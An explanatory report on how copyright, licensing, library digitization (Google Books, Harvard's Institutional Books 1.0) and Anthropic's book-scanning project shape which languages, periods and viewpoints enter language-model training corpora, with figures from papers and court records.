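# How licensing deals and digitization choices decide whose knowledge and values enter AI model training

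## How text reaches a training corpus, and where access and cost select it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, the text its developer first trains it on. The corpora for the best-known models contain trillions of words from websites, books, newspapers, scientific papers and computer code, and a growing amount of text that other models generated.

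Someone has to collect, scan, buy, copy or license the writing in a training corpus, and each step costs money or needs another party's consent. Works that are cheap and legally safe to obtain enter the corpus more easily. The choices of libraries, publishers, courts and AI companies may therefore affect which facts a model learns, which cultures it covers well and which moral and political views its answers express.

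### Pretraining, data mixtures and post-training

Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word. Models divide text differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) ran several tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) over about a million scanned volumes from Harvard's library. One produced 248 billion tokens and another nearly 312 billion.

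Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) write in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that developers usually pretrain a model on very large "generic" collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and then train it on narrower datasets for particular tasks. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. The later training, called post-training, uses instructions, sample answers and ratings to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

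*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the proportions, because the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, released the data and code for every stage of this model family. The larger model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, followed by two much shorter stages on more selective text. These three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Its small size does not make post-training a minor influence, because it comes last and deals directly with how the model answers people.

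Developers also decide how much of each source to use, and these proportions are called the data mixture. The developers of Olmo 3 drew a mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, leaving some text out and repeating some. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains how the developers of Soofi S calculated their mixture. They multiplied the number of tokens in each source by the number of times the model was to read it, so a source with a multiplier of zero stayed on their list but contributed nothing. They used these multipliers to raise German to 15.3% of the text pool for the second phase of training.

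The mix of training data can change during a run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out a plan in which web text falls from 69.91% of the first stage to 25.81% of the second and 10.49% of the last. Web text still makes up roughly 60% of the whole because the first stage is much longer than the others. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a run of 5.1 trillion tokens in which nine languages, including Bengali, Urdu and Kazakh, were added only after 4.1 trillion tokens, when the developers reduced the weight of English and some other material to make room.

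### Copyright and the five routes

Most books from the past hundred years are still in copyright, so a developer who wants to use them needs either permission or a legal ground for using them without it. Developers need neither for works in the public domain, which copyright doesn't protect. In the United States, the public domain includes nearly everything published before 1931. In much of Europe, protection lasts until 70 years after the author's death. For newer works, US developers rely heavily on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the work's market. In 2025, a federal judge accepted a fair use argument for books that the AI company Anthropic had bought and scanned.

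Web crawling is usually the largest of the five routes. A crawler is a program that follows links between pages and saves what it finds. Developers download Common Crawl's archive, run their own crawlers, or do both. The cost per page is tiny, and no one has to agree in advance, although site owners can opt out through instructions in a file named robots.txt. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it designs its crawler, GPTBot, to respect those instructions. Anthropic makes the same commitment for its crawler, ClaudeBot, with the qualification "where appropriate", in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5. Crawling misses text that isn't online and much of what is behind paywalls and passwords. It also favours some open pages over others. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites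 research in which crawlers over-represented older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites, and notes that outsiders do not know how the leading companies' crawlers rank pages.

Shadow libraries, which are online collections of books copied without the rights holders' permission, give developers recent, in-copyright books at almost no cost per title. Their holdings depend on what people took the time to upload. Developers who use these copies can face large legal costs later. Anthropic settled one case over such copies for $1.5 billion.

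A developer can also buy printed books and scan them. The fastest method is destructive scanning, in which workers cut off the binding, feed the loose pages through a scanner and discard the paper. Where fair use applies, the developer doesn't need a contract with the publisher, but it does need to find a copy for sale. A book that never circulated widely in print is therefore hard to get, however important it is to the people who wrote and read it.

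Licensing deals give developers text that its owners keep off the open web, such as newspaper archives and publishers' files. Developers either pay rights holders individually or buy a collective licence that covers many authors or publishers. Each negotiation has a fixed cost, which is likely to favour owners of large catalogues over small presses and individual writers.

The last route is a public-domain or library release, in which an institution scans works it may lawfully share and publishes the text for anyone to use. Such collections are free and carry little legal risk, but the works are old because they became free to use when their copyright expired.

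### The chain of selection for a book

A book passes through up to eight steps on its way to a model. An author has to get it published. A library has to collect it, or booksellers have to keep selling it. Someone has to scan it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then has to convert the page images into text correctly, which is harder with faded print, old typefaces and scripts that have had little OCR development. The developer needs a legal basis for using the text and has to acquire the file. The text then has to pass the developer's quality filters, and finally the developer gives it a weight in the training mixture, which may be zero. The order can vary, and a failure at one step can cause another later. For example, if OCR turns a page into a jumble of letters, a filter will probably discard it.

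Quality filters can favour some groups' writing over others'. A common type scores each document by its resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, and drops the low scorers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites work by Gururangan and colleagues in which filters of this type favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters and finds that most are more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than text in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak.

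Other filters look for offensive content. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four of them on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender people slightly more often. Two students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The filter rates cover only sentences that had already been flagged, and the students' sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so these figures are evidence of unequal treatment but don't show how much of the web as a whole would pass the filters.

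Unequal pass rates multiply. Let N be the number of works a group has published, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be its pass rates, each one the fraction of works reaching a step that get through it. The group's share of the corpus is then:

share = (N × p₁ × p₂ × … for that group) ÷ (the sum of N × p₁ × p₂ × … over all groups)

When every group starts with the same number of works, N cancels out and only the pass rates matter. The following example uses invented figures for two languages with 1,000,000 published titles each, and it merges some steps for brevity.

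| Step | Language A | Language B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Held by a library | 600,000 (60%) | 100,000 (10%) | 6 |
| Scanned | 300,000 (50%) | 50,000 (50%) | 6 |
| Legally cleared | 120,000 (40%) | 20,000 (40%) | 6 |
| Kept by filters | 108,000 (90%) | 12,000 (60%) | 9 |

The two languages start out equal, but the corpus ends up with 108,000 titles in language A and 12,000 in language B, a split of 90 to 10. Library collecting caused most of this imbalance. If libraries had held 60% of the titles in each language, the split would have been 60 to 40, whereas equal filtering at 90% would only have brought it to about 86 to 14. Scanning and legal clearance together removed four-fifths of the titles that libraries held, but they didn't change the split because they affected both languages equally.

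The example also shows a limit on what an AI developer can repair. The developer controls filters and mixture weights, but librarians may have made the decisive choice generations earlier, for quite different reasons. Training the model on language B's books nine times for each pass through language A's would even out the two languages' shares if the books were of similar length. But the model would still be training on the same 12,000 books, without the other 988,000.

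### Knowledge, representation and values

Researchers have to measure how a share of the training corpus affects the finished model, and they need different tests for three possible effects.

The choice of training texts affects what a model knows, for instance whether it can answer questions about a particular book or pass an exam in a particular field. Leaving out a book may have little effect on this knowledge if reviews, encyclopedias and other websites repeat its contents, but a considerable effect if they do not.

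Cultural representation is how much, and how accurately, a model covers the languages, places and traditions of different groups. A model may cover a people extensively but inaccurately if outsiders wrote most of the available text about them. *Data Caricatures* examines 12 open corpora and finds that as few as 0.007% of documents contain African American Language, some of which comes from song lyrics on websites. Adding more lyrics would raise that figure but provide few examples of how people talk at work or at home.

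The effect on values concerns which judgements a model makes on moral or political questions, and whose values those judgements match. A model may be able to explain a religious tradition in detail and still give advice that conflicts with it. Of the three effects, this one is the hardest to trace back to a choice about scanning or licensing, because post-training acts on it most directly.

### What developers disclose, and what stands in for disclosure

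Hardly any developers list what they trained their leading models on, so researchers can rarely study these effects by comparing a model with its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main models. The average score was 31% for how companies acquire data and 15% for the data's basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight companies scored zero on basic properties, and only IBM named the sources it licenses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness. IBM, however, received full marks on both topics, which suggests that a company can disclose this information if it chooses to.

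European law now requires public summaries of training content, but these have so far provided little information. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text but names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It describes the languages as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", without percentages. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no and wrote of "broad partnerships". Anthropic answers yes to the same question but identifies no licensor, and it describes its printed material in a single sentence about "acquired physical texts". *GPAI Training Transparency*, from a research group called the AI Accountability Lab, grades the summaries from A+ to F. It gives both companies' summaries a D+ for usefulness, while several small developers of open models get an A+. The group found no summary for 46 models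 that it believes need one.

Researchers therefore work from other evidence. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, and court records are the best source on how particular companies obtained particular books. These records cover only what the parties disputed, and rarely show how heavily a company weighted the books in training. Anyone can count what is in an open dataset, but the developers who publish them tend to be smaller, and even they may be limited in what they can disclose. Droste and colleagues, for example, give only aggregate figures for the sources they license commercially. Researchers also run controlled experiments, in which they train two or more models that differ only in their training text, such as with and without a collection of books, and compare the results. This is the most direct evidence of cause and effect, but the cost of training usually keeps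 the models far smaller than commercial ones, and any difference may shrink or grow in a larger model.

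## Google Books and the Harvard release: what research libraries collected and what was scanned

In December 2004, Google announced that it would scan books from five research libraries (Harvard, Stanford, the University of Michigan, the University of Oxford and the New York Public Library) and make them searchable online. Other libraries joined later, and by 2019 Google counted more than 40 million scanned books. Google and the libraries chose books without large language models in mind, because none existed in 2004, but their choices still determine much of what AI developers can get from libraries. Since 2025, anyone has been able to examine the results for Harvard in detail.

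### From the shelf to HathiTrust

Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Googled Library* (2005) reports that Google's staff set up in Harvard's off-campus depository with scanning equipment that the company would neither describe nor let anyone photograph. They started with a trial of 40,000 of the five million books stored there. Google paid for everything except some support costs, and outside observers guessed that it was spending about $10 per book. If the trial went well, Google was to scan all 15 million of Harvard's books within five to ten years, but it eventually scanned about one million.

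The Authors Guild and several publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books that were still in copyright. A judge rejected a proposed settlement in 2011, and the publishers settled separately the next year. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the scanning was fair use, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2016. The appeals court gave weight to the fact that Google offered the public only a search tool and short extracts. Google similarly argues on the Google Books help pages that its display does not replace buying and reading a book. The ruling did not settle whether a company may train a language model on scanned books.

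Google gave each partner library a copy of the scans of its books. In 2008, a group of US universities founded HathiTrust, a shared digital library based at the University of Michigan, to hold these copies. The Authors Guild sued HathiTrust as well. In 2014, an appeals court ruled that HathiTrust's full-text search and its access for people who cannot read print were fair use. HathiTrust now holds more than 18 million volumes, most of them scanned by Google. Its staff also research the copyright status of individual books, and the Harvard team later relied on their findings to decide what it could release.

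### Holdings, exclusions and contracts

Google could scan only what its five partner libraries had bought. Lavoie, Connaway and Dempsey compared those libraries' holdings with WorldCat, a shared library catalogue that then listed about 32 million print books (*Anatomy of Aggregate Collections*, 2005). Together the five held 10.5 million of them, or a third. Of those 10.5 million, 61% were in only one of the five libraries, so adding or losing a partner would considerably change which books Google could scan.

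English made up 49% of these 10.5 million books, which is low for four American libraries and a British one. Lavoie and colleagues explain that large libraries tend to buy the same English books but different books in other languages, so the non-English share rises when duplicates are counted once. However, WorldCat mainly covers North American libraries, and the comparison left out any book that none of its members bought. Dempsey, responding in *L'ogre anglophone* to a French commentator who had found the figures reassuring, cautions that they describe the libraries' collections, not what Google and the libraries chose to scan.

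Google promised not to scan any book that a partner library considered too fragile, and it also skipped books too large for its equipment. These exclusions probably affected some kinds of books more than others. Cheap paper from the late nineteenth century turns brittle sooner than good paper, so inexpensive popular books may have been less likely to be scanned.

Copyright excluded far more books. Using 1923 as a rough dividing line, Lavoie and colleagues estimated that over 80% of the five libraries' books were still protected, and half had appeared after 1974. Michigan let Google scan books of any date, whereas Harvard, Oxford and the New York Public Library kept to books they considered out of copyright. The University of Iowa Libraries, a later partner, concentrate on material they can make widely available, including public domain works. Only 16,902 volumes on Harvard's list of scans,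 or 1.6%, are known to be in copyright. Because fair use eventually protected Google's scanning of newer books, Harvard's own caution kept most twentieth-century books out of its files.

The contracts also limited what libraries could do with their copies. Michigan's agreement with Google, which the university published, required it to try to stop third parties from downloading the scans for commercial purposes. Harvard's team had to download its files through a Google system, which took at least 15 days because Google first had to convert most of them into a downloadable format. Cargnelutti and colleagues thank the Google Books team for having "cleared the way for their release". A library could therefore need Google's cooperation to publish the text of its own books in bulk, even if it held the scans and knew the copyright had expired.

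### What is in Institutional Books 1.0

The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the Harvard Law School Library, released the public-domain part of Harvard's scans in June 2025 as *Institutional Books 1.0*. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes. The team could retrieve 1,004,977 of them, and suspects that Google never scanned at least some of the rest. HathiTrust's records marked 983,510 as free to use. After dropping those without usable text, the team released 983,004 volumes containing 242 billion tokens.

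About a fifth of the cleared volumes, 196,171, are in the public domain only under US law. A European developer may therefore need permission for books that an American competitor can use freely.

These books would be a small part of the largest training corpora, about 2.4% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens if each book were used once. Their length makes them more useful than that share suggests. Developers need long, coherent documents to train models to handle long inputs, and more than 629,000 of the volumes exceed 100,000 tokens each. The developers of K2-V2, an openly released reasoning model, used the collection for this purpose, and two other groups have used it to help train models almost entirely on old books.

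The ten largest languages account for about 90% of the collection's tokens. The table below compares the languages in Harvard's scans with those in the catalogues of all five original partners.

| Language | Five partners' print books, 2005 (Lavoie and colleagues) | Harvard volumes (Cargnelutti and colleagues) | Harvard tokens (Cargnelutti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 46.56% | 43.83% |
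| German | 10% | 14.82% | 17.30% |
| French | 8% | 12.79% | 14.01% |
| Spanish | 5% | 2.73% | 2.24% |
| Russian | 4% | 1.43% | 2.05% |
| Chinese | 4% | 0.60% | 0.82% |
| Japanese | 2% | 0.15% | 0.32% |
| Latin | 1% | 2.03% | 3.19% |
| Arabic | 1% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

German, French and Latin have larger shares in the scans than in the catalogues, and Chinese, Japanese and Spanish have much smaller ones. The copyright cut-off is a likely reason, because American research libraries bought heavily from Germany and France in the nineteenth century and built up most of their East Asian and Latin American holdings later. The comparison can't prove this, because it compares one library with five, and Harvard may have sent fewer of its East Asian books to Google. Still, Harvard has one of the largest East Asian libraries outside Asia, which suggests that the shortage of Chinese text comes partly from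 the choice of what to scan, not only from what American libraries bought.

The scans contain 1.99 billion tokens of Chinese and 0.80 billion of Arabic. Latin has 7.72 billion, nearly four times as many as Chinese, and Welsh has 0.61 billion, not far behind Arabic. Hindi and Swahili are missing from the published list of the 30 languages with the most volumes, so each must be the main language of fewer than 539 volumes, the figure for Ukrainian in thirtieth place. At the collection's average length, 539 volumes would hold about 124 million tokens, or 0.05% of the total. Sanskrit, which European and American scholars studied intensively in the nineteenth century, is the main language of 1,046 volumes. Harvard's librarians were buying for professors who read the classical languages of Asia, and what a model learned about India from these books would largely reflect those professors' interests.

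The counts for smaller languages may be wrong. The language-detection software found 652 million tokens of Interlingua, an artificial language published in 1951, and 537 million of Mozarabic, a medieval language of Spain that survives in only a few texts. It almost certainly mistook Latin, Italian, Spanish or damaged text for these languages. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that such detection is never fully accurate, so their total of 379 languages is probably too high.

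Publication dates are even more concentrated than languages. Of the 729,604 volumes with a valid date, 650,979 (89%) appeared between 1820 and 1920. The first decade of the twentieth century accounts for 131,338 volumes, and the 1930s for only 4,960. Nearly a third of the collection has no usable date, partly because the team set aside periodicals, whose catalogue dates often cover a whole run.

Four subjects make up about 60% of the volumes listed:

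- language and literature, 23.76%
- law, 12.94%
- philosophy, psychology and religion, 11.58%
- science, 11.17%

The social sciences follow with 5.10%, agriculture with 3.70%, medicine with 3.21% and technology with 1.69%. Cargnelutti and colleagues obtained these figures by training a small model to assign subjects from catalogue details such as title, author and year. Its output matched existing labels for 97.8% of 1,000 test records, but librarians have not checked it. Some categories are narrower than their names. The training examples for "history of the Americas" were all books catalogued under "Indians of North America" or "Indians of South America". Those for "world history" came from a single catalogue heading, so the 0.73% assigned to that category is probably too low.

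### One of each book

Scholars debated the biases of Google's scans long before AI developers wanted them. Google publishes counts of how often words and phrases appear in its scanned books, by year of publication, and many researchers used these counts to track cultural change. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) object that the corpus resembles a library, with one copy of each book. A bestseller therefore counts no more than a book hardly anyone read, and one prolific author can noticeably change the frequency of a phrase.

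Their second objection concerns scientific writing. They compared the English word counts of different decades between 1800 and 2000 using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If a word makes up a fraction p of all words in one decade and q in another, and m is the average of p and q, the word contributes

½ p log₂(p/m) + ½ q log₂(q/m)

to the total. A word used equally often in both decades contributes nothing, and the largest contributions identify the words that changed most. In the twentieth century, many of these were typical of academic publishing, such as the years that appear in citations. Apparent changes in how people wrote about time could therefore result from libraries buying more scientific texts. Only one of the English datasets, the second version of the fiction set, largely escaped the problem.

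Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who works with digitized books, partly defended Google Books in Slate's *Research Suggests Google Books Isn't as Helpful as Some Believed* (2015). He welcomed the study for supporting what scholars had suspected, but put more of the blame on people who read a story into any rising or falling line. He thought Google Books wasn't a bad corpus for studying cultural change, but that nobody can study it with only one corpus.

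HathiTrust shares these features because it holds mostly the same scans. The twentieth-century growth in scientific publishing had less effect on the Harvard release than on Google's full corpus, because most of Harvard's books are too old. The release's professional writing is also more often legal, and "Law reports, digests, etc" is the most common subject heading in its catalogue data, with 13,906 volumes.

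The collection also contains some books more than once. Cargnelutti and colleagues identified 41,366 volumes as likely near-duplicates of others. A year later, *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reported a search of all 1.4 billion paragraphs, which found that 57% of volumes contained at least one duplicated paragraph. Almost all of the detected repetition was between different books. John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon*, for example, fills three volumes and appears again in an anthology. Because publishers reprint books that sell and scholars quote works they admire, these repeats give well-known works slightly more weight. A developer who deletes every duplicate before training removes that weight and leaves one copy of each book, which is the condition that Pechenick and colleagues criticized.

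### OCR quality by period and script

Google supplies an OCR quality score for each volume, and Harvard's volumes average 88 out of 100. A second tool, which estimates how much of a text is recognizable language, gave nearly the same average. But the two scores differed by about 10 points for both eighteenth- and twentieth-century books, and Cargnelutti and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. The second tool also supports only 80 languages, so it is least reliable for the scripts where errors are hardest to find.

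Lowry-Duda and colleagues tried a different measure. They had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read each paragraph and recorded how well it predicted the text:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability given to each correct token) ÷ (number of bytes in the paragraph)

A low score means the text is predictable. The lowest score in the collection, 0.03, is for a patent index column that repeats "General Electric Company". The paragraphs with the highest scores are mostly garbled OCR.

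The typical score is about 2.5 for volumes from the seventeenth century, 1.4 for those from the mid-nineteenth and 1.0 for those from the mid-twentieth. OCR errors explain only part of this decline. A modern model also predicts old spelling and vocabulary less well, and its training data may have included some of the later books. English shows nearly the same decline even though its OCR is fairly consistent across periods, which suggests that changes in the language account for much of it.

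Bits per byte also vary by script. Lowry-Duda and colleagues sorted languages by whether their punctuation works roughly as it does in English. Volumes in the 138 languages where it does average 1.66 bits per byte, compared with 2.18 for the other 112, which include Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Either poorer OCR or the model's weaker knowledge of these languages could produce the gap.

Cleaning software can also work better for some scripts than for others. The team's program for deleting running headers, the titles printed at the top of each page, removed an average of 347 lines per English book and 8 per Chinese book. Spot checks suggested that it performs worse on languages written vertically, because OCR software puts their headers in unexpected places.

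The first release widened this inequality. Cargnelutti and colleagues repaired broken lines and removed stray page numbers only in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish texts. The 2026 version extends this cleaning to all of the roughly 250 main languages in the collection. The team measured the effect with a score out of 100 for how efficiently a tokenizer can encode a text, which falls when OCR has broken words into fragments. The score rose from 88.6 to 89.2 for the five languages cleaned earlier and from 64.6 to 68.5 for the others. Occitan, Persian and Arabic gained the most. The remaining gap reflects both OCR quality and the way tokenizers split less common languages into more pieces.

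Tables remain a problem in every language. The only volume missing from the new version is a digest of Dutch court decisions, which is almost entirely one long table. Some faults date from the scanning. Lowry-Duda and colleagues removed nearly two million duplicate pages, mostly pages scanned twice. An extreme case is a *Memoir of Isaac Richardson*, in which 560 of the 692 scanned pages were repeats.

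### What web filters do to library text

Developers usually clean training text with software designed for web pages. Lowry-Duda and colleagues argue that much of this software works poorly on books, and they released their version, Enriched Text, as an alternative. Keeping only English text, a common first step, would discard half of the Harvard collection.

Removing duplicates causes a different kind of damage. Repeated text on the web is often menus, advertisements or copied articles, but in a book it may be a legal clause or a line of scripture, and deleting it leaves the surrounding argument incomplete. Among repeated Latin paragraphs of at least 200 characters, 39% are in books mainly in another language, which fits the way scholars quote classical, legal and religious texts. English would lose the most text, because the team marked 8.1% of English paragraphs as duplicates, compared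 with 2.4% for German and 0.6% for Russian.

Filters that remove unpredictable text are likely to do more harm to older books and less common languages. If a developer deleted the least predictable quarter of all paragraphs in the Harvard collection, the cut-off would be 2.03 bits per byte. This would remove more than half of a typical seventeenth-century book and more than half of the paragraphs in the group of languages that includes Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. A filter meant to remove bad OCR would also remove a good deal of the collection's variety. Lowry-Duda and colleagues therefore advise users to compare paragraphs within each book rather than apply one limit to the whole collection.

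The team's own software labels most material instead of deleting it, so developers can decide what to drop. It records each paragraph's detected language, predictability score and any duplicates, and stores title pages, indexes and bibliographies separately. The team also provides a filtered version that omits duplicates and the most and least predictable tenths of each book. Many developers will probably use this version because it needs no further work, so the team's choice of default may matter more than the options it leaves open to developers.

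Lowry-Duda and colleagues did not train models on differently filtered versions of the books. The amount of text each filter would remove can be counted, but the filter's effect on a finished model remains untested.

### Who pays, and what the public gets

Google paid for the original scanning, and AI companies now help pay to turn the scans into training data. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the first Harvard release with unrestricted gifts, and by 2026 Meta and the trading firm Jane Street were also funders. According to Harvard Law School's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet*, the release took months of collaboration with technology companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Users had downloaded the release more than 45,000 times when the article was published.

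Money from AI companies is also reaching libraries that still have material to scan. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* describes how the Boston Public Library has been digitizing French-language newspapers read by Quebec immigrants in New England in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When OpenAI approached the library, the library's staff insisted that anything they digitized would be available to everyone. Such funding can add sources like these newspapers, which record a minority community in its own words. Newspapers are also expensive to process because their pages mix columns, headlines and advertisements. infoDOCKET's *A New Research Initiative From the Harvard Law School Library* (2024) reports that the Harvard initiative announced at its launch that it was developing new methods to extract newspaper text.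 The initiative also planned to study how the newspapers affect what models can recall.

The first argument for releasing library text is that its source can be traced. Greg Leppert, director of the Institutional Data Initiative, told The Christian Science Monitor that much AI training data has not come from original sources, whereas anyone can trace these books to the physical copy that a library collected and scanned. Public release also gives more developers access to the text. Google has kept its own copies of what it scanned for its partners, and a small laboratory could not afford to repeat the work. In a message announcing the release, Leppert wrote that the initiative wants to establish "public-interest leverage in the AI ecosystem". Libraries that supply text companies need may be able to influence how those companies document and use it.

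Although the works were in the public domain, users initially had to identify themselves and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. The team shared the page images only with researchers and libraries that asked for them. Cargnelutti and colleagues defended this approach as a way to build relationships with users, but the restrictions made the books harder for a small company to use than text from an ordinary web crawl.

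Supporters also say the Harvard scans could help models handle languages with little digital text. The scans contain at least 10 million tokens in each of 105 languages and at least one million in each of 230, and Cargnelutti and colleagues cite research suggesting that a few million can noticeably improve a model for such a language. But one million tokens is about four average volumes, and some of the text is labeled as the wrong language. When Lowry-Duda and colleagues looked for 30 volumes in each of 250 languages to train their cleaning tools, they found 30 in only 82 of those languages.

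The initiative warns of racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the collection, and advises against treating it as a balanced source on any topic. Most of its medical books and accounts of colonized peoples are more than a century old. Developers can add newer writing from other sources, such as Common Corpus, a larger open collection, but scanning cannot supply nineteenth-century books by people whom publishers of the time ignored. The initiative has not reported an experiment comparing models trained with and without the Harvard books, so their effect on a general-purpose assistant is unknown.

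## Buying and scanning printed books: Anthropic, Meta, Apple and their suppliers

Most of the books in Harvard's release are more than a century old, so developers who want large numbers of recent books need other sources. Anthropic began buying printed books and scanning them in 2024, under the name Project Panama. Meta has acknowledged a similar effort, Project Vellum, and authors suing Apple allege that it has one called Project Borders. Nearly everything known about these projects comes from copyright lawsuits. Anthropic's case has the fullest record and is the only one of the three in which a judge has ruled on the scanning.

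### Project Panama

Anthropic started with pirated books. According to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he took at least five million copies from the shadow library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on these files for legal reasons, but it kept them.

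In February 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little trouble as possible. That spring he sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing books for AI training, then let the conversations drop. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher. Turvey's team instead wrote to large distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk.

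The Washington Post reported on Anthropic's Project Panama on 27 January 2026, after a judge unsealed thousands of pages from the case, and The E-Sylum's *AI Created by Destructive Digitization* (2026) reprints parts of the article. An internal planning document described the project as an "effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added that Anthropic did not want the work to become known. Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, often bought in batches of tens of thousands. Its suppliers included the used-book companies Better World Books in the United States and World of Books in Britain.

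The Post found that Anthropic's staff had considered other suppliers: the New York Public Library, an unnamed library that was "chronically underfunded", and the Strand, a large used bookstore in New York. The Strand told the newspaper that it sold Anthropic nothing, and the documents don't show whether any library sold the company books.

One company that later worked for Anthropic proposed scanning between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) quotes the company's description of a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" for taking books apart. A recycling company would collect the paper. Anthropic received a PDF of each book, with page images and machine-readable text, and built its own catalogue of the collection.

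The contractor cut the books up because loose sheets can be scanned much faster than bound pages. To finish in six months, or about 130 working days, it would have had to scan between 3,800 and 15,400 books a day. If a book has 300 pages, or 150 sheets, and a scanner takes 100 sheets a minute, one machine could scan 320 books in an eight-hour shift. Someone who turned the pages by hand and photographed 1,000 an hour would finish about 27 books in the same shift.

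Anthropic chose which of the books it bought to use for training. Its engineers checked the books and the catalogue for language, subject and whether the authors were famous, then copied the sets they considered best for training. Alsup describes two models that Anthropic trained on different subsets of the scanned books, each a fraction of the whole. The company also tested the effect of using more books, fewer books or different ones. Outside researchers would need comparisons like these, but the results are not public. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixtures and then took it back, and the dispute over it was still open when Alsup ruled.

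According to Alsup, Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly because they offered reliable facts, organized analysis and absorbing stories. Anthropic wanted "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of", according to one internal document. In another, from January 2023, a cofounder suggested that books could teach a model to write well instead of imitating "low quality internet speak". This standard favours professionally edited prose over an unedited family memoir or village history, even if nothing else records the same events.

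### What the court held in Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, before any trial, Judge Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's training, its scanning and its pirated library.

Alsup held that training language models on the books was fair use. He considered the purpose highly "transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the books to make something different in kind. The authors argued that training a model resembles teaching a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup answered that authors cannot charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. The authors had not alleged that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, gave users copies of their work, and he wrote that the case would be different if it did.

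Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy, replaced it with a file that was easier to store and search, and kept the files inside the company. Alsup assumed that the authors could have charged more for digital copies than for printed ones if the law had barred Anthropic from scanning, but he held that copyright gives them no right to divide the market in this way.

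Alsup did not extend that protection to the pirated library. Anthropic had kept millions of downloaded books as a permanent collection, including books it had decided not to train on, and he held that later fair use of some of them did not excuse taking them all.

Alsup's reasoning on purchased books gives companies a legal motive to destroy the printed copies, as well as a practical one. He stressed that the number of copies never rose because Anthropic discarded each original, and he found its case stronger on this point than Google's, where the libraries kept their books. If a company scanned a book and then gave the original to a school, there would be two copies, and this argument would be weaker. The company could still rely on the other parts of the ruling, and the Google Books decision had allowed scanning without destruction.

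Alsup was a trial judge, so other courts may decide differently. In the same month, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar lawsuit, but his reason was that the authors had failed to show that Meta's models could harm sales of their books. Authors with better evidence of lost sales might still win.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

In 2025, Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement left the rulings on training and scanning in place. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected complaints that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). She awarded the lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested.

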